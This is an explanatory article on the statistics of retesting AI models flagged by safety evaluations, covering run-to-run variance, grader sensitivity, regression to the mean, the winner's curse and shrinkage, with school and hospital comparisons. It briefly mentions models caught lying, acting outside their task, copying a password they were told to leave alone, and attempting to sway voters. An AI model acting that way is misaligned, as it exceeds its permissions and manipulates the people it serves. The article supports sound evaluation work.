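# Retesting AI models flagged by safety evaluations: reliability, regression to the mean and confirmation rules

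## What does it mean to flag a model and to test it again?

A safety evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could cause harm. The models tested are mostly large language models, programs that write text and can also operate other software that a developer connects them to. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as how well it breaks into computer systems. Others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or taking actions outside the assigned task. Depending on the results, developers may train a very capable model to refuse certain requests from the public, or hold back the release of a badly behaved one. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before they decide on a release.

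Testers flag a model when its result crosses a line they set or lies far from the results of other models. A retest is any second evaluation of that model. If the retest produces another flag, the cause may be the model or a fault in the test that repeats. If it does not, the model may have improved, or the first result may have been bad luck.

### How an evaluation produces a number

SORRY-Bench, a safety test of a widely used type, has 440 requests that a model should refuse, ten in each of 44 categories such as terrorism, financial crime and medical advice. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) sent each request to a model and passed the response to a grader, which decides whether the response counts as a failure. A grader can be a person or an ordinary program, but this one was a second language model that the benchmark's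 makers had trained on 2,640 human-labelled examples to recognise substantial help with an unsafe request. The score is an average over all the requests, so a model that fulfils 44 of the 440 scores 10%. The software that supplies the tested model's prompts, tools, memory and limits is called the harness.

Fraser and colleagues then ran the benchmark five times on the same small models. They judged that the scores varied enough between runs that a researcher's conclusion could depend on whether a model scored well by chance.

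Much of that luck comes from the way language models write. A model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score z, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. T is the temperature, which the tester or developer sets. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case in which a customer-service agent has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. Looking up the order has a raw score of 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the denial has a probability of 1.9%. At 0.5 it falls to about 0.1%, and at 2 it rises to 7.9%. If a denial is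 the failure a tester is looking for, changing this one harness setting would change the failure rate, even though the model and its raw scores stay the same.

Testers can switch off the random draw and always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding or temperature zero. This removes only some of the variation. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a commercial server processes many users' requests in batches, and that the mix of requests in a batch can slightly alter the raw scores before any token is chosen. Results vary for further reasons when the model is an agent, meaning that it acts through tools over many steps. One different word can lead to a different search or file edit, after which the two runs have little in common. A live web page may also have changed between runs.

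A response is one draw from many that the model could have given. A finite test can therefore only estimate the true rate, which is the failure rate the model would show over endless runs of the same kind of test. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) notes that a prompt with no failures in a few tries may still have a failure probability above zero. For example, a prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 81% chance of producing no failures in four tries (0.95 to the fourth power). *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, attacks each agent four times per task. The measured attack success rate rises from 46.0% with one run to 55.0% with four.

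### Three kinds of flag

A model gets an outlier flag when its score is far from those of its peers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to single responses. On a scale that classifies the values a response expresses, an outlier differs by at least 4 points from the responses of at least 9 of 11 other models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most outliers, for nearly opposite reasons. Some of Grok 4's outliers were misbehaviour, such as an attempt to sway voters. Claude models stood out by refusing requests that other models answered, so an outlier flag does not prove that a model is dangerous.

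A model gets a threshold flag when its score crosses a fixed line, regardless of how other models score. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are an example. They are set below a danger level so that crossing one triggers a closer assessment.

Testers raise a single-act flag when they catch a model doing something serious even once, such as copying a password it was instructed to leave alone. They don't need to compare the model with other models or set a threshold.

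"Still flagged" means something different for an outlier flag than for a threshold flag. For example, testers might evaluate a hypothetical model A and four peers. They give an outlier flag to any model that fails more than twice as often as the median of its peers, and a threshold flag to any model that fails at least 10% of the time.

| | First round | Retest after the peers got worse | Retest with the peers unchanged |
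|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's failure rate | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Median of the four peers | 4% | 11% | 4% |
| Outlier flag | yes | no | yes |
| Threshold flag | yes | yes | no |

In the middle column, model A has not changed. It loses its outlier flag only because the other models now fail more often, which is not an improvement in model A. In the right-hand column, model A's failure rate drops just enough to clear the fixed line, but the model is still far enough from its peers to be flagged as an outlier. Real grading schemes can also have a moving reference point. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, calibrates its grades against the best systems accessible at the time, so a model's grade can change when those systems change.

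Suppose model A was flagged for a single act, copying the password in one of 1,000 runs, and did not repeat it in a second 1,000 runs. If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, a second round with no copying would still happen 37% of the time. The retest gives the developer some evidence about how often the act occurs, but it doesn't show that the model will never do it again or undo the evidence that it once did.

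### What a retest keeps and what it changes

A score is the sum of three parts:

observed score = true rate + systematic error + random error

Random error varies by chance from run to run, or from one set of test items to another. Systematic error repeats, as when a grader always misreads one model's style. If a tester repeats a test exactly and subtracts one score from the other, the true rate and the systematic error cancel and only random error remains. To detect a systematic error, the tester therefore has to change the part of the test that causes it.

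The simplest retest keeps everything the same and generates new responses. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a retest of this kind on four checkpoints, or saved versions of a model. In the first run, a version trained with a method called GRPO gave 20 unsafe responses to 200 prompts, 3 percentage points worse than the baseline, which gave 14. Both runs used the same files and greedy decoding, but in the second the GRPO version did 5.5 percentage points better than the baseline. A developer who flagged the GRPO version after the first run would have cleared it after the second.

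Two test runs can also produce similar totals even when many individual verdicts change. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), an engineering test rather than a safety test, gave Claude Opus 5 the same 18 flawed problems twice. The model rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but only 11 of the 18 verdicts matched. Four rejections had changed to acceptances and three acceptances to rejections.

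Other retests grade the saved responses again. If the same grader labels the same text twice, any difference between the labels is the grader's random error. Using a new grader, or giving the original one new instructions, can reveal the original grader's systematic error. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 wordings of the grading instructions with a single grader model, and the harmful-response rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. With a threshold of 25%, the wording would have determined whether the model was flagged.

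Changing the items tests whether a result depends on the particular questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* explains that the items are a sample. A set of 200 coding problems is one draw from all the possible coding problems, and another draw would rank models somewhat differently. Psychologists call different versions of a test that aim to measure the same thing parallel forms, and they call the agreement between two administrations of one test its test-retest reliability. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, apply both ideas to AI models. They offered models a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens in a game, and located the sure amount at which each model switched. For Claude Opus 5, that switching point had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens over repeats of the same prompt, and it moved by 1.459 tokens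 when all the offers arrived together instead of one at a time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the corresponding figures were 0.030 and 0. The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but larger numbers mean less stability on both measures, so it was the less stable one. Although a standard deviation and a gap between two versions are different quantities, someone who only repeated the original prompt would have missed the larger movement in Opus 5's switching point.

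Retesting a model in a new harness can show that a result depended more on the test set-up than on the model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares tests run through a system's programming interface with tests run through the chat window that ordinary users see. On BBQ, a test of social bias, one version of GPT-5.4 had a test-retest reliability of 95.5% through the programming interface and 91.0% through the chat window. On WinoGrande, a common-sense test, the figures were 95.9% and 77.5%. Conversation length also affects results. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable conversational behaviour, ranked 15 models on opening messages and again on longer conversations. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order.

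A retest by a different team can reveal the first team's mistakes and blind spots. Outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge and think of other ways to probe a model, according to NPR, but they often work in a hurry. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A rushed retest that finds nothing is a weak reason to remove a flag.

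Finally, a tester may change the checkpoint. The retest then measures a different model, usually one that the developer has tried to repair. Chance in training can also affect the score. Fraser and colleagues trained a small Llama model five times on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. After four passes through the data, the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the five runs. If a developer changes the checkpoint, the prompts and the grader at once and the score falls, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

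### Repeatable and wrong

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, and validity is whether it measures the right thing. The Stanford chapter illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are perfectly reliable but wrong.

The study of the four checkpoints contains a real case of the same hazard. Its testers had a language model regrade one run's saved outputs five times, and 98.67% of the verdicts were unanimous. But the script recorded a response as safe whenever the call to the grader failed. A response whose call failed all five times would therefore get five matching verdicts of "safe", which would raise the repeatability figure. The testers did not save the number of failed calls, so the size of the distortion is unknown. According to the paper, the regrading measures the grader's repeatability on fixed text and does not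 estimate the models' safety.

Statistical measures of reliability do not catch systematic errors. Test-retest reliability is the share of score variation across a group of models that is not random error. If a grader consistently misreads one model's style, and this shifts that model's score away from the others in every round, the shift is counted as a stable difference between models. The error can therefore make the test look more reliable.

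### Flag persistence

The share of flagged models that receive the flag again is a conditional probability:

flag persistence = P(flagged in round 2 | flagged in round 1)

If testers flag 20 of 200 models and a retest flags 12 of those 20 again, persistence is 60%. This rate has to be compared with how often the retest flags models that were not flagged the first time. If it flags 9 of the other 180, or 5%, a previously flagged model is twelve times as likely to be flagged on the retest as an unflagged one, so the first flag was informative. If both rates were 10%, the first round would have predicted the retest no better than choosing models at random.

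A test's persistence depends on the kind of flag and on what the retest changed. Random error lowers it, partly through regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme first score to score closer to average the second time. Systematic error can keep it high, so a grader could be wrong about every flagged model even if 95% of them are flagged again in an exact repeat.

No study appears to have flagged a group of AI models in one round of safety testing and counted how many were flagged again in the next. Existing studies repeat safety tests, regrade responses and compare rankings. For now, any figure for how often flags persist is an inference from related evidence.

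The closest related study looks at the best models on a capability test. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) used results from 173 models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where two models tied for first place at 79.2%. They ranked the models again on each of 5,000 random draws of 268 tasks, with repeats allowed. The tied leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the model in third place came first in 26.4%. First place changes easily when the leaders are this close, and a smaller set of tasks gives noisier results than the full test. A safety flag on a model that fails three times as often as its peers should reappear much more consistently. The study also resampled existing results and did not collect new responses.

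Regrading the same answers gave a very different result in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026). The main grader judged the same ten models ten times, and the sets of the top one, three and five models were identical every time. With some of the other graders, the top three or top five changed. These repeats tested only the graders' consistency, because the models' answers, which vary by chance, were not sampled again.

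## Why do flagged models tend to look less extreme on a second test?

Random error raises some models' measured failure rates and lowers others', and over a whole round of testing these errors roughly cancel. But the models with the highest measured rates tend to be flagged partly because they fail often and partly because random error raised their scores. On a second test, their random errors will average about zero, so as a group they will score closer to the mean, even if nobody has changed them.

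In 1886 the English scientist Francis Galton reported this pattern in human families in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*. He compared the heights of 928 adult children with the average heights of their parents, 205 couples, after multiplying every woman's height by 1.08 to put both sexes on one scale. When a couple's average height was above or below the population average of 68¼ inches, their children's heights were, on average, only two-thirds as far from it. Galton had seen the same pattern years earlier in seeds, where the offspring of large seeds were smaller than their parents and the offspring of very small seeds were larger.

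Galton attributed this regression to ancestry. A child inherits partly from remote ancestors, whose average height is that of the population, and their contribution dilutes the parents' deviation. But his table also showed regression in the other direction. The parents of an unusually tall man deviated from the population average, on average, only a third as much as he did. Parents do not inherit from their children, so Galton explained this without heredity. People near the average are so numerous that a very tall man is more often an unusually tall son of middling parents than a typical son of very tall ones.

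Moderately bad models outnumber very bad ones, so a very bad test score often comes from a moderately bad model that had an unlucky run.

### The regression formula

Suppose a tester gives a group of models the same kind of test twice. For each model:

first score = true rate + first error

second score = true rate + second error

The derivation assumes that a model's true rate stays the same between the tests. It also assumes that the errors average zero, have the same variance in both rounds, and are unrelated to the true rates and to each other. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.) Under these assumptions the variances add:

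variance of observed scores = variance of true rates + variance of errors

The true rate is the only thing the two scores share. Their covariance, which measures how far they move together, is therefore equal to the variance of the true rates. The best straight-line prediction of the second score from the first has a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of the first scores. This slope is the test-retest reliability, r:

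r = variance of true rates / variance of observed scores

expected second score = mean + r × (first score − mean)

If r is 1, luck doesn't affect the scores, and the model should get the same score again. If r is 0, the differences between models are all luck, and the best prediction of every model's second score is the mean.

Systematic error shifts both scores by the same amount, so the formula counts it as part of the true rate.

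### Twenty models with 200 prompts each

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Twenty models have an average failure rate of 5%, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A tester gives each model 200 prompts and will draw 200 fresh prompts for the retest. For a model with true rate p and a test of n prompts, the standard deviation of the chance error is:

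√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 0.0154

That is about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a variance of about 2.4. The true rates have a variance of 2², or 4, so:

r = 4 / (4 + 2.4) ≈ 0.63

A model that scores 10% is 5 points above the mean. Its expected score on the retest is 5 + 0.63 × 5, or about 8.1%. On average, about 3.1 of the 5 extra points were real and 1.9 were bad luck. Unusually good scores regress too, so a model that failed 1% of the time should fail about 2.5% on the retest.

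Now suppose the tester flags every model that scores more than two observed standard deviations above the mean. The observed standard deviation is √6.4, or about 2.5 points, so the line falls at about 10%. If true rates and errors both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), 2.3% of models will cross it. With only 20 models, most rounds would produce no flag at all, so it is easier to picture 1,000 models of the same kind. The tester flags about 23 of them in the first round. The chance that both of a model's scores cross the line is about 0.6%, so:

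flag persistence = 0.0060 / 0.0228 ≈ 26%

Only about six of the 23 models therefore score over the line again on the retest. About 17 of the other 977 also do, so the tester again has 23 flagged models, but most of them are new. A model flagged on the first test is still about 15 times as likely as an unflagged one to be over the line on the retest.

Persistence is low because most flagged models score only slightly above the line. Their average first score is 11.0%, and their expected average on the retest is 8.8%, which is below the line. The table repeats the calculation for other values of r, with the line always two observed standard deviations above the mean.

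| Reliability (r) | Expected retest score after a first score of 10% | Flagged models over the line again | Other models over the line on the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 18% | 1.9% |
| 0.63 (the example) | 8.1% | 26% | 1.7% |
| 0.7 | 8.5% | 32% | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | 9.5% | 59% | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 9.8% | 70% | 0.7% |

In the example, reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take about 1,070 prompts per model. Even at that reliability, four in ten flagged models would not be flagged again on the retest, though the models themselves had not changed.

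These figures assume that the second test uses new prompts. If the tester reuses the first 200, any bad luck in which prompts were chosen affects both tests. A second flag is then more likely, but it is weaker evidence about how the model responds to other prompts of the same kind.

### What a lower second score means

A model that had a 10% failure rate on the first test and has not changed has about an 83% chance of a lower rate on the retest. If a developer changed the model between tests, the failure rate would usually fall even if the change did nothing, so the fall alone is not evidence of improvement.

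A model that loses its flag on a retest can still be worse than average. Suppose the model that scored 10% scores 8% on the retest and drops below the line. The two tests together cover 400 prompts, with a failure rate of 9%. Applying the formula to this larger test gives an expected true rate of about 8.1%. Under the example's assumptions, the chance that the true rate is 5% or lower is below one in a thousand, so the model is almost certainly still worse than average.

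Hospital monitoring has the same problem. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch intensive care units from 2013 to 2023, found that a unit could have elevated mortality for several years in a row and still fall inside the 95% limits in one or more of those years. Someone who checked each year separately could conclude that the unit was performing like other units.

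The line can also exaggerate the difference between two models on either side of it. In the example, a model with 21 failures in 200 prompts is flagged and a model with 19 is not, though a difference of two failures is very weak evidence that the first model is worse. *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* explains that it is easier to show that a hospital differs from the national average than from another hospital, so a flagged hospital may not differ significantly from some rated average.

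### The winner's curse

Testers often pick out the worst model in a round instead of setting a cutoff in advance. This creates the same bias, known as the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) explains that when someone picks the best of several noisy estimates, the winner's estimate tends to be too high, especially when it has many close competitors. In a safety test, the "winner" is the model with the highest failure rate, so its measured failure rate tends to be too high.

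In the 20-model example, the highest score will average about 9.7%, while the model that gets it will have an average true rate of about 8.0%. If all 20 models had a true rate of 5%, the highest score would still average 7.9%, and the tester would single out a model no worse than the rest. This bias shrinks when one model is far worse than the others, because luck then has little influence on which model scores highest. The correction that Zrnic and Fithian propose also shrinks as the gap between the highest-scoring model and the others grows.

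Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate two quantities that people call the winner's curse. They study experiments in which a firm compares treatments and adopts the best one, but the distinction carries over:

- The selective winner's curse is the gap between the winner's score and its own true value. In the example it averages 9.7 − 8.0, or about 1.8 points before rounding.
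- The global winner's curse is the gap between the winner's score and the true value of whichever candidate is really the most extreme. The truly worst of the 20 models has an average true rate of about 8.7%, so this gap averages about 1.0 point.

The difference between the two, about 0.8 points, is how much worse the truly worst model is, on average, than the model with the worst score. It is above zero because these are sometimes different models, so a developer who investigates only the model with the worst score may be investigating the wrong one.

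### Shrinkage

The usual correction for the winner's curse is shrinkage, which moves each score towards the group mean according to how noisy it is. In its simplest form it is the regression formula again, used this time to estimate the true rate:

estimated true rate = r × score + (1 − r) × mean

In the example, a score of 10% becomes 8.1%. A noisier score should move further toward the mean. If a tester had given one model only 50 prompts, its score would have a chance error of about 3.1 points and an r of about 0.30, and a score of 10% would become 6.5%.

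Shrinkage can overcorrect real outliers, and Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta (2026) explain why in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. Meta runs thousands of experiments on product changes and tends to launch the ones with the best results. When every experiment gets the same shrinkage factor, the correction grows in proportion to the distance from the centre, without limit, so a real outlier loses the most. In the 20-model example, a score of 20% would become 14.4%, although its 15-point gap from the centre is far too large to be sampling error on 200 prompts.

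Their method gives each case its own factor, which depends on how far the result is from the centre. In the example, with the chance error held at 1.5 points, their formula lowers a score of 10% to 8.8% but a score of 20% only to 19.4%, because it treats a result far outside the usual range as probably real. Mudd and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on Meta's own experiments, where it reduced bias more than the alternatives they compared it with. Nobody appears to have tested it on safety scores.

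Shrinkage of this kind also cannot correct for every sort of selection. Mudd and colleagues describe a team that tests a single product change many times and estimates its effect using only the successful tests. That estimate needs a further correction. The equivalent in safety testing would be to run one model ten times and report only the worst run.

Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulations. The uncorrected score did best when the treatments differed a lot, but when they were similar, the best method for removing bias was cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to choose the winner and another to estimate its value. A retest on fresh prompts has the same advantage, because its score played no part in flagging the model. The winner's curse therefore does not affect the retest score, provided the developer reports it without averaging it with the first score.

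### Flags counted twice in schools and hospitals

Researchers in other fields have counted how many extreme cases stay extreme. In *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates*, McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues (2009) estimated the effect of each mathematics teacher in five large Florida school districts on pupils' test scores in each school year from 2000–01 to 2004–05. They left out teachers with fewer than 15 pupils, divided the rest into fifths by estimated effect, and compared which fifth each teacher fell into in consecutive years.

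About a third of the teachers in the bottom fifth were there again the next year, compared with the 20% expected by chance. About one in ten moved to the top fifth. Similarly, about a third of the teachers in the top fifth stayed there, and about one in ten fell to the bottom fifth. Results varied by district. Among middle school teachers, for example, the share who stayed in the bottom fifth ranged from 24% to 42%.

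These counts can be used to test the normal-distribution calculation. For a correlation of 0.3 between years, the calculation predicts that 32% of the bottom fifth will stay there, which agrees well with the count of about a third. That correlation is within the range of 0.16 to 0.39 measured in the statistical model that produced the rankings. However, the bottom fifth is a much less extreme cutoff than two standard deviations, so this agreement does not show that the calculation works as well for the few most extreme cases.

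Teachers and their classrooms also change from year to year, while a saved model checkpoint does not. McCaffrey and colleagues separated the noise in pupils' scores from real or classroom-level changes between years, and found that about half of the variation among elementary teachers that was not noise did not carry over to other years. They also cite a 1990 study by Deadrick and Madigan in which sewing machine operators' earnings had a correlation of 0.92 from one week to the next but only 0.55 over 23 weeks. Because a checkpoint stays fixed, a flag on it should persist more often than a teacher's ranking with the same amount of noise, provided the harness and grader also stay the same.

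The study also suggests that stable scores can be inaccurate. Of the three statistical models that McCaffrey and colleagues compared, one gave clearly the highest correlations between years. They concluded that its extra stability probably came from bias. Some teachers get stronger pupils every year, and this model did not fully adjust for that, so it repeated the same error each year.

Hospital outliers resemble safety flags more closely, because the cutoff is more extreme. *Detecting Hospital Outliers in Post-Pancreatectomy Care Using Funnel Plots* (Bernard, Cottenet and colleagues, 2021) compared deaths after pancreatic surgery in 176 French hospitals with the number expected for each hospital's patients, using limits that widen for hospitals with fewer expected deaths. Ten hospitals fell outside the 95% limits in 2009–2014, although chance alone would put about nine there. Six fell outside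 in 2015–2018, and three of those had been outliers before.

That is a persistence of 30%, compared with a rate of 1.8% (3 of 166) among the other hospitals. Both figures are close to those in the 20-model example, but this is partly coincidence, since one more or one fewer repeat outlier would change the persistence by ten points. The count of ten is also uncertain, because Bernard and colleagues list seven hospitals beyond a stricter 99.8% limit and it is unclear whether the ten include them. If they do not, 17 hospitals were outliers in the first period and persistence was 18%.

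Bernard and colleagues also tested whether each hospital's mortality had changed more than the overall trend. By that measure, only three hospitals had improved and one had worsened. At least seven hospitals lost their outlier status, so at least four of them lost it without a detectable improvement.

Rankings can change a lot between tests even when reliability meets the usual standard. *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings* (Glance, Nerenz and colleagues, 2021) examined 28 outcome measures for US hospitals, such as deaths after a heart attack. The median test-retest reliability was 0.78, above the 0.7 that reviewers of such measures commonly accept. Yet on the median measure, 70% of hospitals moved to a different tenth of the ranking from one reporting period to the next. The two periods, 2014–2017 and 2015–2018, share most of their data, so non-overlapping periods would probably have agreed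 even less.

When Glance and colleagues used statistical tests to sort hospitals into low, average and high performers, only 3.8% changed class between periods on the median measure. The median measure put 96% of hospitals in the average class, so nearly all of the agreement comes from hospitals that were average both times. If 4% of hospitals are flagged in each period and 3.8% change class, about half of the hospitals flagged in the first period lose their flag in the second, and a similar number of others gain one. Likewise, 96% of models could keep the same status on a safety test even if half of those flagged the first time were not flagged the second.

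Good results don't always last either. *Identification of outliers and positive deviants for healthcare improvement* followed 14 US veterans' health facilities that were in the best tenth for avoiding overtreatment of diabetes in 2009. Seven were in the best tenth again in at least two of the next four years, but only one was in all four.

### Where the formula fails

Under a normal distribution, very bad models are the far end of a continuous range. Some may instead form a separate group, for example because a training error affected only them. Suppose one model in 20 has a defect that makes it fail 12% of the time, while the rest average about 4.6%. With a modest spread among the ordinary models, the overall mean is still 5% and the standard deviation of the true rates is still 2 points. If a defective model first scores 12%, the formula predicts a retest score of 9.4%, but its retests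 will actually average 12% and cross the line nearly four times in five. A tester who relied on the formula would attribute much of a real defect to bad luck.

Failure rates near zero cause a different problem. A rate can't be negative, so if most models rarely fail and a few fail often, the distribution has a long tail only on the high side. Scores also move in coarse steps. If every model had a true failure rate of 0.5%, a test of 200 prompts would produce one failure on average, and 26% of the models would have two or more, so they would appear to fail at least twice as often as they really do. For rare failures, it is better to calculate with the counts than with a bell curve.

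Chance error also grows with the failure rate, at least for rates below 50%. With 200 prompts, it is about 0.7 percentage points for a model that fails 1% of the time and 2.1 points for one that fails 10% of the time. The straight line is still exactly right for predicting the average second score if the true rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for proportions. The persistence figures in the table are less reliable because they assume that every model's error has the same spread.

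Differences in test size make the errors even more unequal. In the example, a model tested on 50 prompts has about an 8% chance of scoring above the 10% line, compared with 2.3% for a model tested on 200. Models with shorter tests will therefore receive a disproportionate share of the flags, and their flags will be the least likely to recur on a second test. McCaffrey and colleagues similarly warn that teachers with few pupils will be over-represented at both extremes.

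This may help explain a strange result in the hospital study. Across all hospitals, more hospitals changed quartile on the measures with higher reliability. When Glance and colleagues left out hospitals with fewer than 500 cases, the relationship reversed, and each extra 0.1 of reliability was associated with a drop of 7 percentage points in the share of hospitals changing quartile. They concluded that test-retest reliability should not be used to judge these measures. A narrower reading is that a single reliability figure is a poor guide when it covers both very noisy and very precise scores.

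The share that stays in place can also differ between the two ends of a ranking. McCaffrey and colleagues cite a 2007 study of Chicago teachers by Aaronson, Barrow and Sander, in which 36% of teachers in the bottom quarter stayed there the next year, compared with 57% of those in the top quarter. If the distributions were normal and the errors equal, the two shares would be the same.

In practice, a tester also has to estimate r, and 20 models are too few to estimate it precisely. The tester can calculate the variance due to chance error from the number of prompts and subtract it from the variance of the observed scores, but the observed variance is also uncertain. In the example, an observed variance one standard error too low or too high would put r at about 0.45 or 0.72. The predicted retest score for the model that scored 10% would then range from 7.2% to 8.6%.

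Finally, the formula needs the right mean. Suppose the flagged model scored 10% and belongs to a family of small models that average 9%, but the tester compares it with a mixed group that averages 5%. The formula then predicts that its score will fall to 8.1%. If the spread and error within the family are the same as in the earlier example, the score should fall only to about 9.6%, so using the mixed group's mean overstates how much of the high score was due to chance.

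## How much do safety scores change when the same test is repeated?

How far a flagged model's score falls on a second test depends on the test's reliability, for which the 20-model example used invented numbers. Several studies have measured random error directly by repeating a test on an unchanged model with the same prompts and grader. Models often change their answers to individual prompts, but the changes largely cancel out when averaged over hundreds of prompts. Whether the remaining error could remove a flag depends on how far apart the models' true rates are.

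### The same harmful prompts, twenty times each

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four openly available models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. The prompts came from BeaverTails, a public dataset for safety research. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A grader model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label. (These figures are from the paper's second version and differ from those in the first.)

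A retest would change fewer verdicts than this suggests. Many safety tests have only two outcomes, safe and unsafe, so a change from refusal to partial help may not change the verdict. The average share of prompts that changed label fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance, and to 11.4% when it was counted as refusal. The 20 responses also came from four temperatures, while a tester repeating a test would normally keep the temperature fixed. Across five responses, between 13% and 24% of prompts changed label at temperature 1, and between 5% and 12% at temperature 0.

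The share of prompts that change label also depends on how many responses a tester collects. A prompt counts as changed even if only one response in 20 differs from the rest, so adding responses can raise the share but not lower it. A single retest compares only two responses per prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, 23.6% of prompts changed label across five responses. On average, 7.4% of the responses to a prompt differed from that prompt's most common label, so two single runs would disagree on at most about 15% of prompts.

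Larsen also found that, across all temperatures, a single response matched the majority verdict of the 20 responses in 92.4% of cases, and three responses matched it in 95.0%. With the temperature fixed, one response matched the majority of five in 94.2% of cases at temperature 1 and 97.7% at temperature 0. These percentages are somewhat too high because the single response is also counted when determining the majority. If a model were equally likely to refuse or comply, one response would match the majority of five 69% of the time, but would match a fresh response only 50% of the time.

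The unstable prompts were mostly requests near the edge of what the models had learned to refuse. The most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 responses for 89% of the 112 copyright requests, but for none of the 15 self-harm prompts. A test with many borderline requests will therefore give noisier results than a test of the same length made up of blatant ones.

Some of the changes at temperature 0 came from the software that ran the models. Llama's responses matched word for word across seeds on 73.4% of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B's matched on 17.6%. When Llama's responses were identical, the grader changed its label in 0.2% of cases, so nearly all of the instability at this temperature came from differences in the model's responses.

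The study has only one author, and its largest model has only 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so it does not show how stable much larger models are. No human checked the labels. A second grader agreed with the first on 89% of the responses they both labelled, and when Larsen kept only the responses they agreed on, the share of prompts whose results changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen concludes that at least two-thirds of the measured instability came from the models and at most one-third from grading.

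### Why the average is steadier than the answers

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts. A model always refuses 800 of them and is equally likely to refuse or comply with each of the other 200. Two runs will disagree on about 100 prompts, but about 50 verdicts will change in each direction, so the changes will mostly cancel out. The failure rate will average 10%, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points from run to run.

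In general, if pᵢ is the probability that the model fails prompt i and n is the number of prompts:

rerun standard deviation = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

A prompt that the model always or never fails adds nothing to the sum, and a prompt it fails half the time adds the most. The formula assumes that a change on one prompt does not make a change on another more likely.

With new prompts, the formula used for the 20-model example gives a standard deviation of 0.95 points here, larger than for an exact repeat. The difference comes from chance in the tester's choice of prompts, which an exact repeat can't measure because it reuses the same prompts.

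Larsen did not report each prompt's failure probability, but the stability figures put an upper limit on the sum. The table shows the formula's results for the four models, counting any response other than a refusal as a failure. The refusal rates are averages over all 20 responses.

| Model | Prompts that changed label across five responses, temperature 0 | The same, temperature 1 | Refusal rate | Rerun standard deviation at temperature 1, at most |
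|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 78.6% | 0.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 79.2% | 0.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 81.3% | 0.9 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 92.5% | 0.8 points |

Llama's label changed on nearly a quarter of the prompts, but its overall refusal rate would usually stay within one or two percentage points of its average. On a test of 100 similar prompts, the same instability would give the refusal rate a standard deviation of up to 2.7 points.

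Changes in verdicts don't cancel out when many of them have the same cause. For example, if a company updates the grader model between two runs, hundreds of borderline responses may move from safe to unsafe together. A longer test would not average out this shift.

### Fine-tuned models vary more

Scores can vary more from run to run after a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further). Fraser and colleagues ran SORRY-Bench five times at a temperature of 0.7, and the gap between the highest and lowest score was generally wider for models fine-tuned on ordinary questions and answers than for the two base models.

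The formula above suggests a possible reason. Fine-tuning made the models fulfil more unsafe requests, and may have turned requests they had reliably refused into ones they sometimes fulfilled. Given the same prompt asking for an insult aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user in one response and wrote xenophobic abuse in another.

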